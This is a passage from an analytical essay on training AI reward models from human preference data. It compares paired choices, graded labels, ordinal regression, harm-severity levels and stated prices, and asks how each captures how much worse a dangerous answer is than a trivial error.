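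The experiment is encouraging evidence for comparison in general but weaker evidence for pairwise labels. The models saw a list of 40 outcomes, all in pounds, so they had the whole range in front of them. A rater of AI responses sees two answers to one request, and usually neither includes an estimate of the harm it would do. The closest equivalent of the list would be a set of answers to many different requests, with the harm of each stated.

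### When ratings and comparisons disagree

If seeing two responses together changes what raters notice, single ratings and paired choices should sometimes disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. People rated individual responses from 1 to 7. In a separate task, people chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether people chose the response with the higher rating.

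The two methods gave different results in about 59 percent of 500 comparisons, mostly because one produced a tie where the other produced a winner. They picked opposite winners in only 14.2 percent. When both produced a winner, they agreed about two times in three. Results for the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar, with 58 percent disagreement and opposite winners in 9 percent of comparisons.

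But the agreement was also barely better than chance. The two sets of answers matched 41 percent of the time, while unrelated sets with the same proportions of wins and ties would have matched about 33 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement may be noise, since people using the same method also often disagreed with each other. Disagreements were more common when the two responses were close in quality. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people value different qualities when rating responses than when comparing them, but their evidence is mixed. They report in their summary that people gave denser responses higher ratings, but in one of their examples density helped a response in the comparison and hurt its rating.

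How people judged the responses also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people judged by ratings, the improvements were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

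*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of paintings, gives a cleaner comparison because the same experts used both methods. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings of flowers and birds, landscapes, or figures, with five experts assigned to each kind. They rated paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Their agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means that all experts rank the paintings identically. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the team equalised the number of judgments.

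Comparisons can produce a more consistent order, at least for paintings. But the experts compared landscapes only with landscapes and flower paintings only with flower paintings, so their choices can't show whether an average landscape is better than a good flower painting. To put the three kinds of painting on a common scale, the team had to use ratings on which experts agreed closely.

Seeing options together can also exaggerate differences. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two earlier experiments on how people predict happiness. FORRT's replication database entry, *Distinction Bias*, lists the overall result as mixed. In the first experiment, however, people who saw several outcomes together overestimated how much happier an author would be after selling 160 books instead of 80, compared with people who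 considered one outcome alone.

Paired choices about a chatbot's tone or style call for caution because a user normally sees only one response and may never notice the difference that decided the comparison. But a wrong dose harms a patient whether or not anyone has seen the right one, so joint evaluation is probably a better guide to harm than to enjoyment.

### Two errors on two prompts

Even with perfect judgment within each pair, training would have no way to weigh one pair against another. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child. Response A gives the right dose, and response B gives ten times as much. Another user might ask for a birthday message. Response C is fine, and response D has a spelling mistake.

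Suppose that if raters scored responses one at a time, the right dose would beat the wrong one in only 60 percent of cases, because either dose looks plausible alone. Side by side, the tenfold difference makes raters look up the dose, and 95 percent choose correctly. The spelling mistake is obvious either way. These invented figures give the following Bradley-Terry gaps:

| Pair | Better response wins, seen alone | Score gap | Better response wins, side by side | Score gap |
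|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose: A or B | 60% | 0.4 | 95% | 2.9 |
| Message: C or D | 95% | 2.9 | 95% | 2.9 |

Side-by-side viewing has helped a great deal. Without it, the reward model would have penalised the spelling mistake about seven times as heavily as the overdose, whereas it now penalises them equally. More careful raters would not change this equality, because if 99 percent chose correctly in both pairs, both reward gaps would be 4.6. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem relies on this lack of a link between prompts.

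Hsee's experiment with gifts shows how people can misjudge size when each item has its own reference point. Some students imagined receiving a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50. Others imagined a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. On a generosity scale from 0 to 6, students rated the giver of the scarf 5.63 and the giver of the coat 5.00. Each group compared its gift with others of the same kind. A rater may likewise judge a spelling mistake by the standards of birthday messages and a wrong dose by the standards of medical answers.

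In practice, raters work through many prompts in a session and may remember earlier ones. Hsee and colleagues note that people who see options one after another can still compare them from memory, and the language models that could see their earlier ratings did something similar. So a rater who has just read about a tenfold overdose may well regard a misspelt greeting as trivial, but a binary label cannot record that judgment.

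Researchers could compare errors across the two prompts by asking raters which they would rather correct, the overdose or the spelling mistake. Hsee and colleagues review evidence that considering unlike problems together can change people's priorities. People rated cyanide fishing on coral reefs as more important than a cancer among the elderly when they considered one problem at a time, but reversed the order when they saw both. Neither ranking of those two problems is demonstrably correct, but almost everyone would correct the overdose before the spelling mistake. Their answer would show that the overdose matters more, but not whether it matters ten times or ten thousand times as much.

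## Whether graded labels or stated prices supply the missing magnitude

To find out how much more an overdose matters than a spelling mistake, developers can ask raters for graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" or, as Whitfill and Slocum propose, for a price. Developers can also decide for themselves how severe each kind of harm is.

### Margins and weights

For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta collected over a million comparisons in which raters also graded their preference, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used these grades to train a reward model. Let $g$ be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one. The usual Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is $-\ln\sigma(g)$. Meta subtracted a margin $m$ that depended on the grade:

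$$-\ln\sigma(g-m)$$

In the version with larger margins, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

The steeper the loss, the harder training pushes the two scores apart. Without a margin, the slope is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when the gap reaches 3. With a margin of 3, it is 0.95 when the scores are equal and 0.5 at a gap of 3. If 90 percent of raters call one response significantly better and the other 10 percent call the other response significantly better, the best-fitting gap is about 5.1 with the margin and 2.2 without it.

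The larger margins improved accuracy only slightly. With them, the helpfulness reward model correctly ranked 80.7 percent of held-out pairs with the strongest grade, compared with 79.1 percent without them, and 62.9 percent of all held-out pairs, compared with 62.5 percent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin because the improvements diminished as its data grew. According to Lambert, most developers who collect grades still reduce them to a winner and a loser.

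At Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the grade outside the logarithm:

$$-m\ln\sigma(g)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" pair counts as three pairs. If everyone who judges a certain kind of pair gives the same grade, both sides of the count are multiplied by the same number and the best-fitting gap stays the same. The gap changes if the raters on one side give stronger grades. Nine raters who say "much better" against one who says "slightly better" count as 27 to 1, which raises the gap from 2.2 to 3.3.

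The weights also matter when a model can't satisfy every pair. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model avoids a critical medical error and the other makes two small improvements. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, avoiding the error outweighs the two improvements. But four small improvements would still outweigh it, even though avoiding the error is worth 500 times as much as each of them.

Wang and colleagues tested the losses on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known winners. The weighted loss scored 92.7. The usual loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, but the margin loss raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8. These figures are ranking accuracies, so they don't measure how far apart a model's scores for the two responses are.

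Raters also disagreed about the grades. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs, and the raters' agreement was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Agreement rose to 0.878. This makes the data cleaner, but it could discard the grade of the only rater who noticed a danger. For example, three people may slightly prefer a fluent answer while a fourth calls it much worse because its dose is wrong, and the procedure would drop the fourth grade.

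### Learning the thresholds from the data

Margins of 3, 2 and 1 are guesses, and the margin and weighted losses can only push scores apart, so a "slightly better" label never makes training shrink a gap that is too large. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories.

Their model divides the possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the thresholds between them along with the scores. For the three grades in favour of a response, the chance that a rater gives grade $k$ is

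$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-g)-\sigma(\zeta_k-g)$$

where $\zeta_1$, $\zeta_2$ and $\zeta_3$ are the thresholds and $\zeta_4$ is infinite. In the version that worked best, the thresholds for the other response are the same numbers with a minus sign, and the interval around zero stands for a tie. Suppose the thresholds are 1, 2 and 3 and the gap is 2.5. The model then expects "much better" 38 percent of the time, "better" 24 percent, "slightly better" 20 percent, a tie 15 percent, and a preference for the other response 3 percent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade that the rater actually gave.

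With these thresholds, a "slightly better" label pulls the gap towards 1.5, the middle of its interval, even if that makes the gap smaller. A "much better" label indicates only that the gap is probably above 3. A response could get that label whether the alternative gives a fatal dose or is merely useless.

Afsharrad and colleagues also describe an older method that turns each grade into a probability, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "significantly better". The losses compare as follows:

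| Loss | Formula for one pair | Effect of "slightly better" | Effect of the strongest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual Bradley-Terry | $-\ln\sigma(g)$ | Widens the gap | The same |
| Margin | $-\ln\sigma(g-m)$ | Pushes the gap beyond 1 | Pushes the gap beyond 3 |
| Weighted | $-m\ln\sigma(g)$ | Widens the gap | Widens it with three times the force |
| Grade as probability | $-p\ln\sigma(g)-(1-p)\ln\sigma(-g)$ | Pulls the gap to 1.1 | Pulls the gap to 2.9 |
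| Ordinal regression | $-\ln P(k)$ | Pulls the gap between two learned thresholds | Pushes the gap above the highest threshold |

Afsharrad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Nvidia's data, once with ordinal regression and once with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the Bradley-Terry model. Its errors also looked much milder. It scored the wrong response higher by 0.50 points on average and about 2.5 at worst, compared with 3.83 and about 20 for the Bradley-Terry model.

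The difference in the number of errors is evidence that the grades contain useful information, but the difference in the size of the errors is hard to interpret. Scores and thresholds can grow together without limit, so the team added a penalty that keeps the thresholds, and therefore the scores, small. In their runs with the penalty, typical scores for held-out responses stayed between about −2 and 2. A model on that scale could hardly make an error of 20 points. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical gap between its scores for different responses.

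The Bradley-Terry model in this comparison also ignored the grades. Ordinal regression did less well against the three losses that use grades with hand-picked numbers. The team compared average scores across the 12 combinations of three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, and the symmetric version beat all three losses in seven of them. Each result came from a single training run.

A test of predicted grades is more relevant to magnitude. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 30 percent of the time and came within one step 73 percent of the time. The team also fitted thresholds to finished models trained with the older losses, and the best of these got 16 percent exactly right and 49 percent within one step. So a reward model can learn something about how strongly raters feel, if its training loss uses that information.

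Standard benchmarks hardly reward this ability. In another experiment, the team moved every training grade one step up or down at random, and the RewardBench average was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the correct grades. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, and random shifts in both directions would partly cancel out over many pairs. But a benchmark that counts only correct rankings would also hardly detect errors in the strengths.

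### Labels for severity

All of these grades describe how much better one response is than another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead labels each response good, normal or bad, which puts answers to different prompts into common categories. The labels improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1 percentage point, averaged over three benchmarks. They still measure quality, and a well-written answer with a dangerous error could look good.

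Raters can also grade the harm itself. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides 265,000 questions and answers labelled with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) defines a scale of this kind. Level 0 is no harm, Level 1 includes slight personal discomfort, Level 2 may involve the death of individuals, and Level 3 covers large-scale casualties and other far-reaching damage. Unlike "much better", these levels refer to what would happen in the world and, at the top level, to how many people would be affected.

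*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses severity levels from 0 to 3 instead of preferences to train reward models for safety. The levels are ordered, but the distances between them are arbitrary. If a training method treated the levels as amounts, three cases of slight discomfort (level 1) would count as much as large-scale casualties (level 3).

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande et al., 2026) describes a reward model that takes as input a conversation and a safety policy the developer writes in plain language, then scores how well the response complies with the policy. The developer can therefore change what counts as a violation without retraining the reward model.

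To teach the reward model about severity without new human labels, the team had a language model divide each category of harm into subcategories and rank them by repeatedly picking the most severe one left. For violence, images of severed body parts might rank near the top. The team used another prompt to turn each ranking into a series of rules. The most lenient rule banned only the worst subcategory, and stricter rules banned more of the list. Given one response and two rules, the reward model learned to tell under which rule the response would count as safer. Its loss included a margin like the one in Llama 2. A response that breaks even the lenient rules should get a lower score than one that breaks only the strictest.

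The team kept a pair of rules only if the stricter one reliably flagged what the lenient one did. This test checks only that one rule covers the other, so it could miss mistakes in the severity order, which the team says it keeps out of the training data. If the language model had ranked insults as worse than murder, the rules would still have been nested and could have passed. The team also inspected 100 pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order of strictness 85 percent of the time, but that is also weak evidence that the harms were in the right order.

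On pairs constructed this way from one dataset, the model was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the best existing model. In an ablation, removing the severity data lowered accuracy from 76 to 58 percent. Jiang and colleagues note that the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so these results show that the model learned the intended order but not that the order is correct.

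They also used the model to train chatbots for five settings, such as a game developer and a public prosecutor's office. These chatbots had the best combined scores for safety and helpfulness. With one of the two training methods, though, they were less safe in all five settings than chatbots trained with an ordinary Llama model as the judge, and their combined scores were higher only because they were more helpful. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the extra violations were, which an average safety score doesn't show.

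### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum argue that grades are unsuitable for measuring magnitude because a rating of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a rating of 1, while $5 is worth five times as much as $1. Dollar values can also be compared across prompts, because a labeler can use the same unit to value a safer dose and a better poem.

The CardinalPrefs dataset contains judgments from five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers hired at roughly $15 an hour. They compared over 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena. For each pair, they chose the better response and entered the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the worse one. These payments were hypothetical. For some of the labels, they instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth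 1. The labelers reported that pricing a pair took 6 to 10 percent longer than simply choosing the better response.

If $w$ is the price of moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model minimises

$$\left(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\right)^2$$

The best-fitting gap is then the average price. This avoids the compression that occurs when a reward model estimates gaps from choice frequencies. Suppose half the labelers are pharmacists who would pay $100 to avoid a wrong dose and the other half see no difference. The average is $50, so the pharmacists' concern still has a large effect on the score. But a single careless answer of $10,000 would also have a large effect, just as a few huge answers moved the means in the bird study.

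Whitfill and Slocum prove that exact prices would identify the best model. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the developer, the price of an improvement equals the difference in value between the two responses. With a price for every pair, minimizing squared error recovers everything about these values needed to compare models. The remaining step is to train for the highest total value.

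The theorem assumes that the prices express the developer's values, whereas in practice they come from five people the researchers hired. Random errors in their prices average out with enough labels. But if these people consistently price large and small improvements too similarly, the theorem's conclusion no longer holds, and collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong prices.

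### Three experiments with prices

In the first experiment, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose and priced the better response to each prompt, and said which model they preferred overall. The researchers then trained a mixture of the two models, either on the binary choices with DPO or on the prices with a corresponding method they call CDPO. With three prompts and a single mixing weight, DPO amounts to counting wins and CDPO to adding the prices.

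Across 401 trials, CDPO favoured the model that the labeler preferred 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for DPO. The methods disagreed in only 48 trials. In those, CDPO was right 44 times and DPO 16 times. (The figures add up to more than 48 because either model counted as right if the labeler had no preference.)

This is the best evidence that the prices are meaningful. It resembles an adding-up test, since the prices of the parts mostly predicted a judgment about the whole. But a person who has just priced three improvements can easily choose the model that matches those prices, whether or not they reflect anything outside the experiment. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising.

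The second experiment simulated human labels with an existing reward model, which scored pairs of responses from a large public dataset. The researchers trained one language model on the exact differences between scores and another only on which score was higher. The first ended up with 50 percent more average reward, and after 2,000 training steps it had already passed the level the second reached after more than 14,000. The researchers conclude that prices would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many prices as comparisons.

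That conclusion depends on perfect prices. The simulated rater reliably distinguished large differences from small ones, and its judgments never changed. The experiment shows how much training could gain from correct magnitudes, but it provides no evidence that people can supply them.

The third experiment repeated the training with the real labels:

| Measure | Trained on binary labels | Trained on prices |
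|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on prices did better on pairs that mattered more to the labelers and worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum wanted this trade-off, since they object that binary labels waste training on polish. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

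The gains are fragile, however. Random guessing would rank 50 percent of the pairs correctly, and several of the figures are below that. The paper gives no standard errors for this experiment. When the researchers varied how strongly training held the model to its starting point, the price-weighted score of the model trained on prices ranged from 28.2 to 75.6 percent. It beat the model trained on binary labels each time, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

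### The objection from the scope literature

Stated prices barely changed when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Whitfill and Slocum describe willingness to pay as a well-established way to measure how strongly people feel, and cite surveys of the field by Carson and others, but they do not discuss scope insensitivity.

How much this matters depends on the scope elasticity of the labelers' prices. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the medical improvement is worth 500 times as much as each small one. If labelers would pay $1 for a small improvement and their prices rise with value at a constant elasticity, the results are:

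| Elasticity of price with respect to value | Price of the medical improvement | Small improvements needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 501 |
| 0.5 | $22.36 | 23 |
| 0.2 | $3.47 | 4 |
| 0.02 | $1.13 | 2 |

If labelers had the shoppers' elasticity of 0.02, two small improvements would outweigh the medical one, and price labels would select the same wrong model as binary labels. At an elasticity of 0.2, price labels would do about as well as the weights of 1 to 3 in the Nvidia loss. Price labels clearly improve on grades only if labelers are considerably more sensitive to size than people have been in many valuation surveys.

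Stated prices probably do reflect the size of differences that appear in the text, because the labeler sees both responses and can price what differs. This reasoning does not extend to harms whose size depends on the request, such as a wrong dose in the nurse's leaflet.

Each labeler also prices about 5,000 pairs on average. Someone who has priced both a misspelt greeting and a dangerous answer has a range against which to judge the next pair, as the language models did when they could see their earlier ratings. But labelers see the pairs one at a time, and stepwise disclosure did not reliably produce sensitivity to scope in the valuation study by Bateman and his colleagues. Five thousand pairs may be enough to overcome this, but Whitfill and Slocum do not report whether labelers' prices became more consistent over time.

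To address the worry about calibration, they normalise each labeler's prices by dividing them by the standard deviation of that person's prices, so someone who enters $100 for a typical improvement has no more influence than someone who enters $1. Normalisation also makes it less important that the payments are hypothetical. In Chung's rainforest study, the ratio between people's offers for the two programmes was similar whether or not they had to pay.

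But dividing all of a person's prices by the same number leaves the ratios between them unchanged. If a labeler enters $1.13 for the medical improvement and $1 for a small one, normalisation preserves the mistake. It could also introduce a new mistake if labelers worked on different kinds of prompt, because the prices of someone who saw only medical questions would be scaled to the same spread as those of someone who saw only poems.

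To check the quality of the data, Whitfill and Slocum examined the distribution of prices, looked at one expensive and one cheap improvement, and measured how well models trained on prices or on binary labels predicted held-out prices. None of these checks is a scope test, because none varied only the size of a harm, as the proposed experiment with a nurse's request would. Their first experiment tests something different but useful, whether a labeler's prices are consistent with the same labeler's overall choice, but a labeler who gives too little weight to grave harms in both would pass.

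The price distribution has thin tails, which means that labelers priced very few improvements at many times the typical one. They may have underpriced serious dangers, since any pairs that involved such dangers should have produced a long tail of very high prices if priced in proportion. But most conversations with chatbots are harmless, so the dataset may have contained few such pairs.

### A broken answer is not a dangerous one

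Whitfill and Slocum show one improvement priced at 6.34 and another at 0.13. In the first, someone asked about common data structures in computer science. The better response explains several of them, while the worse one is only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The second improvement is a slightly more formal and informative definition of the nuclear family.

These prices make sense, but they show only that labelers respond to the quality of an answer, not that they respond to the size of its consequences. The error message is useless but harms nobody, since the user can see that it failed and ask again. A labeler who priced answers only by how satisfactory they looked would pay a lot to replace the error message and very little to replace a well-written answer that recommended a tenfold overdose.

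The third experiment has the same limitation. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet assigned the importance scores by rating how significant the difference in quality was, and its instructions did not mention harm. A gain on "important" pairs therefore means the tested model improved where one answer was much better than the other.

The wording of the price question makes this problem worse, because labelers stated what they themselves would pay to receive the better response. A bad answer to a request for help with a poem mostly hurts the person who asked, but an answer that helps someone defraud pensioners hurts the pensioners. A labeler who thinks like a customer might pay for the more harmful answer. One who thinks like a concerned citizen is stating something close to passive use value, for which scope failures have been a persistent problem. The instructions that Whitfill and Slocum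 report do not specify which point of view to take.

### Who should decide how much worse a harm is

Developers don't have to get the magnitudes from raters. For Llama 2, Meta took the simpler approach of training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. If a prompt seemed risky or the safety score fell below 0.15, training used only the safety score, so helpfulness could not make up for a poor safety score.

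Such a rule is crude because it gives safety priority without setting a separate weight for each degree of harm. A developer could extend it by deciding, for example, that a response likely to kill someone counts 10,000 times as much as a spelling mistake. This is a natural solution in Whitfill and Slocum's framework, which defines the best model as the one the developer prefers. Labelers' prices are an indirect way to learn preferences that the developer could state openly.

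Each source of magnitude depends on different assumptions:

| Source of magnitude | What has to be true | One patient at risk, or 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded labels | "Much better" means about the same on every prompt, and nothing important lies beyond the top grade | Probably the top grade for both |
| Stated prices | Prices rise in proportion to importance and include harm to other people | Different only if labelers take the number into account |
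| Severity weights set by the developer | The developer's weights are right, and raters or a model can assign each response to the right level | Different if the levels depend on the number of people |

Developer-set weights avoid the scope objection in its usual form, because a developer can multiply by the number of patients instead of relying on a feeling about them. The developer's judgment may still be wrong or reasonably disputed, but the weights are written down, so others can criticise them. A labeler's tendency to underweight large harms is harder to see because it is spread across thousands of separate answers.

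The weights also help only if a person or model recognises the harm. On Meta's test set, 89 percent of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of all unsafe responses. A weight of 10,000 has no effect on a fatal dose that the safety model scores as harmless. A developer may therefore do better to set the weights itself and have pharmacists look for such errors.
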